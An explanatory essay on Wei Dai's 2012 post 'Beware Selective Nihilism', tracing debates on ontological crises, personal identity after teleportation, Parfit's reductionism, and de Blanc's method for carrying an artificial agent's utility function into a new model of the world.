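# Wei Dai's "Beware Selective Nihilism": which values to keep when one's picture of the world changes

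## The post and the problem it addresses

Wei Dai published the short post *Beware Selective Nihilism* on 20 December 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site for essays on reasoning, ethics and artificial intelligence. It concerns people who learn that the things they care about do not appear in fundamental physics. Such a person may conclude that one of those things, such as being the same physical object from one day to the next, was never worth caring about. Dai warns that the same reasoning would count against caring about pain and happiness, which do not appear in fundamental physics either. Nihilism here is the view that no value is worth keeping once one has an accurate model of the world. Dai's "selective nihilism" is the habit of rejecting one value at a time on these grounds while keeping others that are just as open to the objection. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's best-known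 writer, did this in his essay "Timeless Identity", and he advised readers to keep all their apparent values for the time being.

Dai is a computer engineer who first became known for cryptography. In 1998 he proposed b-money, a design for electronic cash that the paper introducing bitcoin later cited. He later moved into philosophy. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a 2009 LessWrong post that introduced updateless decision theory, in which a rational agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he describes moving from science through probability and decision theory to the question of what philosophers do when they do philosophy.

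The post drew 47 comments, two of them from Yudkowsky. Its score from readers' votes is 63 on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, compared with 90 for *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, which Dai had published two days earlier. That post contains most of the background, and "Beware Selective Nihilism" is hard to follow without it.

### Ontologies, utility functions and ontological crises

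Dai uses "ontology" to mean the kinds of things that a person's or machine's model of the world contains. An everyday ontology contains cups, cats and people, while the ontology of Newtonian physics contains particles with positions and velocities. A utility function assigns a number to each possible state of the world, as the agent models it, to indicate how good that state is. This dependence on the agent's model causes a problem when the model changes, because a rule for scoring arrangements of cups can't be applied to a model without cups.

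Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, named this problem an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc considers an agent with an old ontology, O₀, and a new one, O₁, which it now believes to be more accurate. Its utility function, U: O₀ → ℝ, assigns a real number to each state of the old model. States of O₁ lie outside the function's domain, so they have no score, and the agent cannot plan until it has some way of scoring them.

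His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The goal depends on the movement of atoms, because temperature does. Someone then replaces the agent's ontology with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent now has a better theory, but it can no longer tell what its goal refers to.

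A designer could avoid the problem by scoring only the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model the agent adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal. He adds that humans and other animals rely partly, but not entirely, on this kind of reward. He proposes a method for translating the old utility function into the new ontology. He ends by saying that humans face ontological crises too, and that researchers should find out which cognitive algorithms people use to resolve them. Dai took up that remark, though he was not sure that people have such algorithms.

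### From a robot to people

*Ontological Crisis in Humans* gives the example of a robot whose job is to find and collect spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world treats everyday objects as basic and has them obey something like high-school physics, with some rudimentary psychology and animal behaviour for the people and pets. The robot's goals are a utility function over this model, which works well enough until a prankster "upgrades" the model to modern particle physics. The utility function needs a list of objects with properties such as shape and colour, which the new model doesn't supply, so the program throws an error and crashes.

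The coins have not changed, and the new model is more accurate than the old one. With enough computing power, it would better predict where a dropped coin will roll. But the robot can no longer connect its model to its goal, and learning more physics will not restore that connection, because the laws of physics do not define a coin.

Dai thinks that people resemble the robot before the prank. Their everyday models divide the world into Self, Other People and Dumb Matter and treat all three as basic, although the world itself does not divide so cleanly. In such a model, pain is like a tag on a person that records how much that person is hurting. Human values take this tag as their input, but a list of particles with their positions and velocities has no such tag.

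This picture also suggests an answer to a puzzle Dai raised a year earlier in *Where do selfish values come from?*. People seem to care about themselves more than about others, yet nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in the brain. If the brain's model already contains an object labeled SELF, a person can be selfish without such a description, just by treating that object differently from the rest. A machine whose model contains only microscopic particles would have to inherit or learn a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

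People have known about atoms for a long time without losing the ability to make decisions. Dai's explanation is that, instead of upgrading, they keep their old model of the world and their old values, and add physics as a patch. They use a formula in certain limited circumstances to improve a prediction, then judge the predicted result in everyday terms. Someone who takes an aspirin relies on chemistry to predict that the headache will go, and never has to decide which pattern of particle movements the headache is. Dai calls this arrangement "rather clever". One reader objected that learning what apples are made of had never made them harder to eat, but that is what one would expect if the patch works.

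Dai doubts that the patch will keep working. It requires that each body have one mind and each mind one body, so that everyone can tell which tag belongs to whom. He imagines a future in which many people have unfamiliar mental architectures, run as huge numbers of copies on all kinds of hardware, or have merged into groups with no clear boundaries between individuals. A case from the discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?* shows that copying one person is enough to make the label SELF ambiguous. A selfish person is about to be copied, and afterwards one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the person would prefer that the chooser give the other copy two units, since both copies will be future selves. The chooser, if it is selfish in the same way, takes the one unit for itself. Neither of them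 could work out from a complete physical description of the copying which object the word "me" should refer to.

When a reader asked for a present-day example, Dai offered the question of when a foetus or baby becomes capable of pain that matters morally, and the same question about animals. The reader was unimpressed, replying that a sliding scale would work for the foetus and that few people seemed to be in crisis over either question. Dai conceded that most people do not have to deal with the problem right away, and explained that he had kept the word "crisis" because de Blanc had already used it. His claim about the patch is therefore mostly a prediction, and how much weight it deserves depends on how likely one thinks copied and merged minds are.

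The LessWrong wiki gives a more familiar example, a believer who loses faith in God. Motives that came from a particular view of life become obsolete, and the person has to rebuild their preferences. Dai doubts that this is an ontological crisis, or at least a severe one. A model with Gods, Self, Other People and Dumb Matter loses only one entry, and one could even say that it is the same model with the number of gods set to zero. Switching to a model of microscopic particles removes every entry at once.

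A commenter objected that a small change in the model can mean a large change in values. Someone might rank God's displeasure above all other evils combined. If they stop believing in God, the only considerations left are ones that used to count for almost nothing. Dai replied that he doubted anyone has such a ranking, since religious people often break what they take to be God's commands, and that a former believer can stop professing the framework and carry on as before. This is a guess about psychology, and it probably does not hold for some believers. But the comparison of the two models does not depend on that guess, because the former believer's model still contains people and can still represent their pain.

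Since nobody had a general solution, Dai thought that LessWrong's writers gave nihilism too little credit. He questioned the reassurance that for humans everything must "add up to moral normality." Human models of the world evolved piecemeal, and evolution doesn't reliably serve people's welfare or long-term interests, so values defined over those models may have no counterpart in an accurate one. Many people also dislike moral arbitrariness and would accept only a principled rule for carrying their values into a new model, but such a rule may not exist for a hodgepodge of heuristics. Dai wrote that existential angst would be legitimate if no other approach to moral philosophy succeeded either.

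One commenter disagreed, and thought the problem was too many answers rather than too few. If the robot only has to keep gathering change in its original surroundings, a great many utility functions over the new model will pass. On that view, nihilism follows only for someone who insists that the right translation be the only possible one. This is a good reply to the suggestion that no answer exists, but it does less to answer the worry about arbitrariness, because someone with that worry would object to picking one rule from a large set of equally acceptable ones.

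Dai did not commit to nihilism. He ended the earlier post by hoping that a single procedure for moving from any ontology to another might solve many ethical problems at once. Two days later, in *Beware Selective Nihilism*, he called himself "far from certain" that nihilism is correct. By then he was concerned about people who act on it piecemeal without realising it.

### What counts as ontologically primitive

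Both posts rely on the phrase "ontologically primitive", which Dai explained only in the comments on the second, after a reader asked what evidence could show whether human beings are primitive. By Dai's definition, a thing is ontologically primitive in reality if the fundamental laws of physics keep track of it and operate on it directly. In Newtonian physics, individual particles meet this condition. In quantum mechanics, the only thing that meets it is the wavefunction, the mathematical object that represents the state of the whole system. Nothing can be more primitive than something else, because the property has no degrees. Dai also calls things primitive in a model when the model treats them as basic. People are primitive in everyday models but not in reality, and the argument of both posts starts from that mismatch.

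Dai offered the definition with the caveat that the topic probably deserved more thought than he had given it. The final laws of physics are not yet known, so nobody can list the primitive things, but he thought it clear that human beings will not be among them.

A thing can fail this test and still exist. The same reader asked Dai whether a being that knew all the facts about primitive things, and could draw every logical consequence, would know that there are tulips. Dai answered that tulips exist objectively, as a fuzzy cluster among the possible arrangements of the world, and that a complete list of facts would include them, but that a mind with unlimited computing power might have no reason to notice that cluster. He compared it to the fact that a certain eight-digit number is prime, which anyone can discover but hardly anyone has reason to look for.

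The commenter Eugine_Nier raised two objections to the definition. One was that physicists can often formulate the same theory in equivalent ways that treat different things as primitive. Quanta Magazine's *The Two Faces of Space-Time* (2024) describes an example, the AdS/CFT duality. Two sets of equations that look nothing alike describe exactly the same physical events, one in a flat, two-dimensional universe and the other in a universe that has an extra dimension of space and fills a volume.

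Dai suggested that in such a case the universe has one ontology or the other, that he cannot tell which, and that he will "just have to be uncertain". He asked whether anyone had a better idea. No observation could reduce this uncertainty. *Realism and Ontology* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which dual models are empirically equivalent but can differ in their fundamental entities, their interactions and even the structure of spacetime. The philosopher Alex LeBrun (2025) identifies a contradiction behind Eugine_Nier's point. Equivalent theories plausibly have the same ontological commitments, and a theory's commitments are plausibly exactly the entities it quantifies over, roughly those whose existence it asserts. These claims conflict because some equivalent formulations quantify over different things. Dai reads the primitive things off the laws, so he can escape the contradiction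 only by denying that equivalent theories share an ontology. His reply does deny this, since it treats the two formulations as rival hypotheses, one of which is false.

A physicist might well refuse to treat them that way, but the dispute matters little for Dai's warning. He needs only the claim that neither formulation includes people or pains in its basic vocabulary, which is true of both.

Eugine_Nier's other objection was that there may be no fundamental level, a possibility Eugine_Nier called a "void cathedral". Dai asked for a mathematical formulation of one, just to show that such a thing is possible. People who think of particle physics as describing the basic building blocks of nature easily assume that there is a fundamental level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this line of thought about physics as one reason philosophers are interested in fundamentality.

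Eugine_Nier's answer starts from the set of all computable universes that agree with our observations so far. It replaces the usual Occam prior over that set, which gives simpler universes more weight, with an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter classifies every collection of universes as either large (measure one) or negligible (measure zero), and one can choose it so that, for each particular level, the universes in which that level is fundamental form a negligible collection. The exchange ended with Dai saying that he lacked the background to work the idea out from so short a description and could find no papers on it, and encouraging Eugine_Nier to write it up.

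The construction is possible if there are infinitely many candidates for the lowest level, but it falls short of what Dai had asked for because it does not describe a world without a lowest level. If every computable universe has a lowest level, given by the program that generates it, then the set of universes with a lowest level includes all of them and has measure one. Someone who held these beliefs would, strangely, be certain that a fundamental level exists while giving each candidate a probability of zero.

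A world with no lowest level may still be possible. In it, nothing would be ontologically primitive in Dai's sense, not even electrons, let alone people and pains. Anyone who discarded values for referring to things that aren't primitive would have to discard all of them, including any about particles. One could also take the absence of a lowest level as a reason to count every level as equally real, in which case referring to people would not count against a value.

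## The comparison between physical continuity and pain

Dai's example of selective nihilism is Yudkowsky's essay *Timeless Identity* (2008), which draws on a long series of posts about quantum physics. Yudkowsky wanted to show that the physics had a practical use, so he applied it to cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope that later technology can revive them. People who hear of cryonics often ask whether the revived person would be the same person. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who understands the physics can answer yes.

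Yudkowsky starts with how most people picture electrons, as tiny billiard balls that each stay the same ball as they move around. Quantum mechanics can describe a particle here and a particle there, but not particle 1 here and particle 2 there, and experiments can test the difference. He compares the particles to the prime factors of 18. Two of the factors are 3s, but there is no further fact about which 3 is which.

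He applies this to a teleporter that the philosopher Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in the traveller's body while destroying it, and a machine on Mars then uses the recording to build an exact duplicate out of new matter. Many people think that this kills the traveller, and they often argue for it by imagining a better scanner that leaves the body on Earth unharmed. In that case, they say, the person on Earth would be the original and the person on Mars a copy, so the person on Mars must also be a copy when the scanner destroys the body. Yudkowsky answers that a body could be "the original" only by containing the original atoms, and that atoms don't have the kind of identity this would require. He concludes that "there is no copy; there are two originals."

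*Timeless Identity* then extends the point to ordinary life. A brain never exactly repeats its state, so nothing at the most basic level carries over from one moment to the next. A chain of causes does continue, along with a pattern of synapses that stays almost the same. Sleep preserves these, and freezing would too if it left enough detail for a superintelligence to work out who the person had been. Yudkowsky doesn't think fifty years in liquid nitrogen is a special kind of interruption. It lasts about 3 × 10⁵² Planck intervals, which are extremely short units of time defined by the constants of physics. But by his estimate, an average of about 2 × 10²⁶ Planck intervals pass even between one neuron firing and the next, anywhere in the brain.

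Part of the essay relies on a "timeless" version of quantum mechanics that Yudkowsky calls speculative, but the objection to "original atoms" follows from standard physics alone.

### Dai's argument in steps

Dai read the essay as concluding that it would be crazy to go on valuing physical continuity, meaning a later body's being the same physical object as an earlier one. Yudkowsky denied that he had discarded any value, but the reasoning is worth examining whether or not it was his. It can be set out like this:

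1. In the everyday model of the world, people are basic objects. Someone using that model can value both physical continuity and psychological continuity (a later mind's carrying on the memories, character and intentions of an earlier one), and people typically do value both.
2. Physical continuity does not exist at the level of fundamental physics.
3. Nothing that is missing from that level is worth valuing.
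4. So physical continuity is not worth valuing.
5. Pain and happiness are missing from that level too.
6. So, by step 3, there is no reason to care about pain or happiness either.

Yudkowsky does not state step 3, but Dai infers it because step 4 does not follow from step 2 without something like it. Some readers doubted that people value physical continuity, but the comparison with pain applies to anyone who does.

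According to Dai, people nearly always agree about which object is the continuation of which earlier one. Nobody wonders, for example, whether the car outside is the one they parked there last night. But people don't fully understand how they make this judgment, and they start to disagree when the cases become exotic. If they ever work out their criteria, these are unlikely to have a simple definition in terms of fundamental physics. Dai thinks all of this is also true of pain and happiness, and offers these similarities as support for the comparison.

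There are three ways to respond. One can reject step 3, in which case one can keep valuing physical continuity unless someone finds another objection to it. One can accept step 6 and become a nihilist about everything. Or one can replace step 3 with a principle that rules out caring about physical continuity but not about pain. Dai warns people who use step 3 against one value without applying it to the others. The commenter Luke_A_Somers protested that Yudkowsky's essay made no claim about pain or happiness, but that is what one would expect from someone applying the principle selectively. Most of the commenters who disagreed with Dai chose the third response and looked for a relevant difference between physical continuity and pain.

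### Whether physical continuity reduces to anything

The commenter Tyrrell_McAllister thought that step 3 used the wrong criterion. In McAllister's view, what matters is whether a thing reduces to fundamental physics, even if it does not appear there. A thing reduces to physics if it can be explained in terms of lower-level things, as heat is explained by the motion of particles. Pain may well reduce in this way, but some talk of physical continuity, such as having the same electrons as yesterday, makes no sense in quantum mechanics. McAllister argued that it is reasonable to treat a concept as morally irrelevant if it refers to nothing in reality, so one can consistently drop physical continuity and keep pain.

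This is a better principle than step 3. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), mentions that there never were any witches, only persecuted women. He uses the case for another purpose, but it fits this principle. Villagers who learned that witches never existed would have to give up the aim of protecting their children from witches, but they would have no reason to stop protecting them from fire.

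Dai replied that Yudkowsky had shown only that physical continuity can't consist in the persistence of particular particles, and had concluded that people should stop caring about continuity without showing that it can't consist in anything else. Dai could explain this jump only by supposing that Yudkowsky was implicitly relying on something like step 3, even though he would surely reject that step if asked.

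One of Parfit's imaginary cases suggests where to look for another reduction, which Dai did not offer. All of a patient's brain cells have a defect that will eventually be fatal, and surgeons can replace them with replicas that lack it. They can do this in a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of the brain, or they can remove the whole brain and then insert all the replicas. Parfit accepts that there is a real difference between the two procedures, since the brain continues to exist in the first, while the body gets a new brain in the second.

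We can describe that difference without labelling electrons. In the second procedure the skull is empty for a while, whereas in the first it is always at least 99 per cent full. The teleporter also leaves a three-minute gap, during which there is a radio signal but no body. One could therefore say that a later body physically continues an earlier one if an unbroken series of bodies, each very like the last, connects them through space and time. With the improved scanner, such a series leads to the person on Earth but not to the person on Mars, so the word "original" has a meaning after all.

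Yudkowsky describes a case in which this would fail. Two brains, identical down to the atom, interact so that afterwards there is no fact about which was which. But that shows only that the concept breaks down in extreme conditions, and it still applies to two bodies on different planets. The proposed definition is rough, and it doesn't show that anyone should care about unbroken series of bodies, but McAllister's principle requires only that the concept refer to something.

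*Timeless Identity* applies a looser standard to the mind than to the body. Yudkowsky says that the chain of causes linking a person's experiences is not fundamental either, and that the pattern of synapses stays the same only in a much higher-level description. He still accepts that description as a good enough basis for saying that the person goes on. But a description of the body in terms of organs and limbs also stays much the same from day to day, so physical continuity can't be ruled out just for being higher-level. Yudkowsky prefers the pattern in the brain because he thinks that whatever leaves the pattern of neurons firing undisturbed also leaves consciousness undisturbed.

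### Whether only experience matters

Two commenters argued that pain differs from physical continuity because of its connection to consciousness. Desrtopa pointed out that the absence of pain at the level of particles doesn't change how it feels to grab a hot iron. But if someone gradually replaced the atoms of your hand, you wouldn't feel that the hand was no longer yours. For loup-vaillant, the important question was whether a thing affects the subjective experience of any being we care about. Physical continuity had seemed necessary for staying alive, but loup-vaillant concluded on reflection that it wasn't, so a cut-and-paste transporter is safe even if it feels unsafe.

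Desrtopa's example does not really test physical continuity, because a hand whose atoms change gradually is like the ship whose planks change gradually, and people who refuse to use a destructive teleporter are not worried about gradual replacement. Still, the two commenters describe a real difference. Pain is a feeling, and a traveller who walked out of the teleporter would feel no different from one who had travelled by rocket.

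Concluding from this that physical continuity doesn't matter requires assuming that nothing matters unless it affects how someone's experience feels. Many people don't believe this. They want their partners to be faithful even if they would never learn of an affair, and they keep promises to the dead. The assumption also counts against valuing psychological continuity. Dai observes that a typical person would refuse to be modified, little by little, into a psychologically very different being. If every stage were painless and the resulting being were just as happy, the assumption would give that person no reason to refuse.

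What matters to loup-vaillant is avoiding death, but we couldn't find out by experience whether the teleporter kills. As Parfit notes about a similar case, the person who wakes up will be inclined to believe that he is the one who went in, and a mere replica would believe this too. Asking whether I can expect to feel that person's pain doesn't help either, because in Parfit's view this is just another way of asking whether that person will be me.

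Someone may accept all this and still hold that only experience matters, which is a respectable position in ethics. But this argument doesn't depend on physics. A person with this view could have dismissed physical continuity before quantum mechanics was discovered, and would also have dismissed it if classical physics had turned out to be correct. So the appeal to experience rejects step 3 and replaces it with a different objection to physical continuity.

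The commenter Emile agreed with Dai's main conclusion but rejected step 3. Emile argued that it isn't crazy to care which side of the road one drives on, even though fundamental physics does not contain "the right side of the road". Contracts and social norms also use concepts that are well defined in everyday life, and Emile asked why, if we can tolerate some imprecision there, we can't tolerate it in our built-in values.

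The example refutes step 3 as a claim about everything people care about. It is weaker against a version limited to what people value for its own sake, since drivers care which side of the road they use because they care about not being killed. A thorough nihilist would ask why being killed matters. Emile's example also raises a difficulty for physical continuity. Which side people drive on is a convention, and whether a body counts as the same one may also be a convention in borderline cases. If so, one might wonder how anything important could depend on it.

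### Parfit and Johnston

Philosophers had argued about this long before Dai's post, which does not mention their dispute. Parfit, who called himself a reductionist about persons, thought that being a person consists only in having a body and a mental life, with no soul. He argued that if one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter in themselves. He concluded that being the same person as someone in the future cannot matter in itself. He thought most of what does matter is psychological continuity and the direct psychological connections between different parts of a life.

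Parfit applied this to the two kinds of brain surgery. Suppose that a person survives only as long as enough of their brain does. The patient then lives through the hundred small operations but dies if the surgeons take everything out first. This difference between life and death consists only in the order in which the surgeons remove and insert cells. Parfit thought that the order could not matter in itself, and concluded that in such a case it would not matter that the patient ceased to exist.

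The philosopher Mark Johnston called this an "argument from below" and thought one could equally well argue from above. On that view, the order of the operations matters because it decides whether the patient survives, and survival matters. In *Reasons and reductionism* (1992), Johnston accepts that many boundaries in ordinary life follow only our deepest practical concerns and don't match any division in the underlying metaphysics. He thinks that if those concerns withstand criticism, the boundaries are as deep as anything gets. That would also answer the worry about conventions.

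Johnston's other objection, as Hidalgo (2024) describes it in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, resembles Dai's. If every fact consists in facts about fundamental particles, and only the underlying facts can matter, then nothing matters, because quarks and electrons do not matter in themselves. Johnston finds this conclusion absurd and therefore rejects Parfit's principle about what can matter. Dai thinks nihilism might be true, so he can't refute a principle by showing that it leads to nihilism. His argument shows only that a person who relies on such a principle has to apply it everywhere.

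Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, applies the argument from below to pain. Suppose that pain turns out to be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, and that other fibres are much like them except for an insulating sheath. Whether a nerve has a sheath hardly seems to matter when considered alone. But if we learned that the sheath makes the difference between pain and no pain, we would conclude that the sheath matters, not that pain is unimportant. Kowalczyk argues that arguments from below can't always succeed unless nihilism is true, but doesn't claim that arguments from above always do.

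The same doubt applies to Parfit's consolation about death. He redescribes his death as the fact that, after a certain time, no experiences will be connected in certain ways to his present ones, and finds that "my death seems to disappear". A toothache also seems to disappear when one describes it as activity in nerve fibres. *Survival by Redescription* uses the argument above to reply that death could be bad even if none of the facts it consists in is bad.

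Parfit replied that his principle covers only cases in which the higher-level fact is merely conceptual. If I know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and someone tells me that there is a copse on the hill, I learn only what to call the trees. Parfit thinks that personal identity is like the copse. Someone who knew all about the physical and psychological continuities, and understood the concept of a person, could work out everything there was to know about who was who. But someone could know how every particle in a body moved, and understand all our concepts, and still be unable to work out all the relevant facts about the person whose body it was. The principle therefore does not extend to the movements of particles, and nihilism does not follow.

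This gives Parfit a relevant difference between identity and pain. He imagines an insect or an extraterrestrial that wriggles after an injury. We know everything about its behaviour and nervous system, and we ask whether it is in great pain or feels nothing. Parfit finds it incredible that this could be a question about words. But if half of someone's cells were replaced, he thinks there would be only one course of events, which we could describe in two ways. If he is right, Dai's comparison is incomplete, because people who disagree about exotic cases of pain are ignorant of a fact, while there is no further fact to discover in exotic cases of identity.

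That depends on whether there is always a fact about what a creature feels. Parfit doesn't argue for this in the essay; he only reports that he can't believe the alternative. Someone who thinks "pain" also has borderline cases, for example in very simple animals, will see much less difference between pain and physical continuity.

Johnston attacked the reply differently, by denying that the relation between identity and the continuities is conceptual. Nobody could discover that there are no souls by reflecting on the concept of a person, and Parfit himself had rejected souls for lack of evidence. Hidalgo thinks that Parfit has no adequate answer. But Parfit says the remaining questions are conceptual only for someone who has "no false beliefs about what persons are", so he can let evidence rule out souls first and make his claim about what is left. This does not answer Kowalczyk's objection.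 The facts about bodies and minds are compatible with there being no persisting persons, and words do not bring new things into existence, so the rule that connects those facts to persons can't be just a rule about words. *Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival* argues that the unimportance of identity follows only with the help of a contentious assumption about how many material things there are.

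Parfit has another argument that avoids the threat of nihilism, because it doesn't rely on the claim that only lower-level facts matter. He imagines that surgeons transplant the two halves of his brain into two bodies just like his own, and two people wake up, each with his memories and character. They are two different people, so they can't both be him, and nothing could make one of them him rather than the other. Yet if only one half had survived the transplant, he would have been the person who received it, and he is related to each of the two people exactly as he would have been to that one. Parfit concludes that he would lose nothing that matters, even though neither of them would be him. The argument doesn't threaten the value of pain or happiness, but it doesn't count against physical continuity either, because each of the two people has half of his brain.

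## Translating a value instead of discarding it, in people and in AI systems

Yudkowsky replied to Dai in the comments that he still cared about continuity. The idea that a person continues by keeping the same particles had turned out to be nonsense, he said, so he was trying to locate continuity in a chain of causes or in a pattern instead. The commenter wedrifid had read Yudkowsky's essay the same way, and thought that he had kept all his values and become somewhat better at expressing them in physical terms.

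On this reading, the essay translates a value by looking for something in the new model that can play the part the valued thing played in the old one. Dai asked whether Yudkowsky was assuming that people can value only one kind of continuity. People might value physical continuity and also value causal and pattern continuity, either as separate values or as what psychological continuity reduces to. If Dai is right, someone who used to value the continuity of both a person's body and their mind, and who now cares only about the pattern, has translated one value and dropped the other. The loss is easy to miss because the word "continuity" covers both.

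Yudkowsky also thought the problem was partly about what to expect, not only about values. He wanted to know whether, after stepping into a *Star Trek* transporter, he should expect to see the next moment or whatever people see after dying in a car crash, which he wrote as "NULL". He admitted this was confused, but he didn't think a confusion about what to expect belonged in his utility function.

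Dai suggested considering other people instead, to separate the question of values from the question of what to expect. Yudkowsky replied that he cares about what other people see happen to themselves, so the same question arises. Dai answered that this depends on how one's utility function defines "people". The traveller sees Mars if a person is a continuing pattern, but sees nothing more if a person is a continuing body. He compared this to asking whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, which depends on whether "sound" means vibrations in the air or someone hearing them. People are ontologically primitive in our everyday models, so we expect a single objective answer about the transporter, but Dai thinks there isn't one.

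The exchange ended there. Both sides agree that somebody on Mars will see Mars, and disagree only about whether that person is the traveller. So a question about one's own future experience could depend on a definition. If Dai is right, Yudkowsky can't use his expectations to choose between the two translations, because he would have to choose one before he knew what to expect.

### Rescuing the utility function

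Yudkowsky later gave a general defence of translating values in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas. He imagines that people value warmth for its own sake. They want the world around them to be warm, not just to feel warm, in the same way that they want their friends to be happy, not just to seem happy. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Nobody gets a feeling of warmth from picturing colliding particles, so some people despair and conclude that the universe contains no heat.

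Others reason that valuable things can be made of parts. Heat is the motion of particles, and a warm bath contains as much of it as ever. Picturing the particles stirs no feeling because human emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world, in which warmth is basic, rather than to one learned from physics. Yudkowsky recommends that when X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X.

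Yudkowsky argues that "There is really no such thing as heat" is a value judgment, although it sounds like a discovery in physics. One could restate it as "Only ontologically basic heat can be valuable." This judgment is close to step 3 of the argument about physical continuity, and Yudkowsky rejects it here, as Dai had predicted.

The rule is easy to apply to heat, which corresponds closely to one thing at the lower level, but other cases are harder. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of fireplaces as one thing, they would discover that these were two different things, and might keep valuing both or change their minds about one. Or suppose someone believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, and that the fluid was what made warmth good. On learning that there is no such fluid, they can go back to the feeling they had before they adopted the theory, and translate that.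 They don't have to start valuing the nearest substitute, such as electricity.

Yudkowsky's reply to Dai treats "the same particles" rather like caloric, as a mistaken theory about something people already cared about. That seems fair, since people kept track of objects and each other long before they had a theory of atoms. But going back to the original feeling does not directly establish that people cared about the pattern in the brain. The reluctance to enter the scanner may be about something else that goes by the same word but has its own physical counterpart, like the heat of a chilli pepper.

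Yudkowsky admits that consistency does not require anyone to rescue a value. He describes three types of agent. The first is confused because its feelings about warmth do not fit its new physics, and it wants to resolve the conflict. The second has erased all its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back. The third feels about the motion of particles as people used to feel about warmth. The second and third are both consistent, so the first can't use consistency to decide which of them to become. Yudkowsky appeals to intuition instead. He says that ending up with a utility function that is zero everywhere does not seem sensible to someone who has not yet settled on any rules. He also suggests asking what you would think if you had grown up knowing the physics and nobody had told you to panic about it.

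This will not persuade a committed nihilist, and Dai might say that intuitions formed within an inaccurate model are what is in doubt. But the three types make his warning more precise. A selective nihilist becomes the second type about physical continuity and the third type about pain. That combination can also be consistent, so Dai's complaint must be that the person reached it by applying a principle to one value and not to the other.

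### De Blanc's map between models

Yudkowsky's rule assumes that somebody already knows what X consists of. De Blanc wanted a procedure by which an artificial agent could find the match for itself. The agent looks for a map, φ, from the states of its new model, O₁, to the states of its old model, O₀. Its utility function, U, already scores the old states, so it can score a new state by translating it with φ and then applying U, which gives it a new utility function, U∘φ. The map can be uncertain. If a new state has a 0.7 probability of corresponding to an old state with utility 1, and otherwise corresponds to one with utility 0, the new state's utility is 0.7.

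The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent observes something that depends on the current state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A matrix A contains the probability of each observation in each state. De Blanc also uses a map from the old model's states to the new model's, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse.

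A good pair of maps allows the agent to use either model to simulate the other. Suppose that it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. It should get roughly what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc's agent therefore chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

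Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two terms with A, which gives matrices of the wrong size. The version above follows his description in words.)

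He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps, and he reported the best result of ten runs. In that result, the ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and the places next to the ends correspond to their old counterparts. The new middle place corresponds to each of the two old inner places with probability of about one half. The right end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

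De Blanc remarks that translating a position into the other model and back nearly recovers the original position. That is true of the ends, but translating the new middle place there and back recovers it with a probability of only 0.276. The loss is harmless because the agent doesn't care about the middle. If its goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the new middle place would have been worth about 0.5, although the original goal gave no value to being half in the right place.

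A made-up example, not one of de Blanc's, takes this to the extreme. Suppose that an old model has two states, "original" with utility 1 and "replica" with utility 0. Both are permanent, whatever the agent does, and they look exactly the same. The new model has only one state. Let q be the probability that this state corresponds to "original". Both old states have to map to the single new state, so most of the terms in the formula are zero. With one available action, what remains is

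−ln q − ln(1 − q).

This is about 2.41 when q is 0.9 and reaches its minimum, about 1.39, when q is 0.5, so the merged state gets a utility of 0.5. U does not appear in the formula, so the result comes from symmetry alone and would be the same if the two utilities were swapped. Yudkowsky, who concluded that there are "two originals", would presumably give the merged state 1. Someone who thinks that nobody survives the scanner might give it 0. The procedure assigns the midpoint without any reason to think that the agent's concerns lie there, and this could change what the agent does if the alternative were worth 0.7.

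De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. Better search would not help with the merged state, because he requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labels the states, and here the states differ only in their labels.

### Recovering the old labels

The commenter atucker proposed finding the mental process that made you label something as a distinct physical object, then describing that process in terms of the new model. You could then work out which things in the new model you would have given that label.

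An anonymous commenter pointed out that this amounts to composing the utility function with an adaptor from the new ontology to the old one, and building the adaptor by reverse-engineering one's own mind. The commenter then had second thoughts, because the old ontology sometimes doesn't make sense. Brain damage can't exist in a simple dualist model, in which the mind is separate from the body, so that model has no label for it. The old model can also contain distinctions that physics does not. If people are basic objects, teleporting someone is a different event from scanning, destroying and reprinting them, but the two may be the same event in a more advanced physics. Atucker agreed that reverse-engineering one's own mind would be hard.

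The proposal would sometimes help with the merged state. If people said "replica" because they had seen the body come out of a machine, a better physical model could include the machine, and the distinction would carry over. If they applied the label without relying on any evidence, the proposal would have no process to recover.

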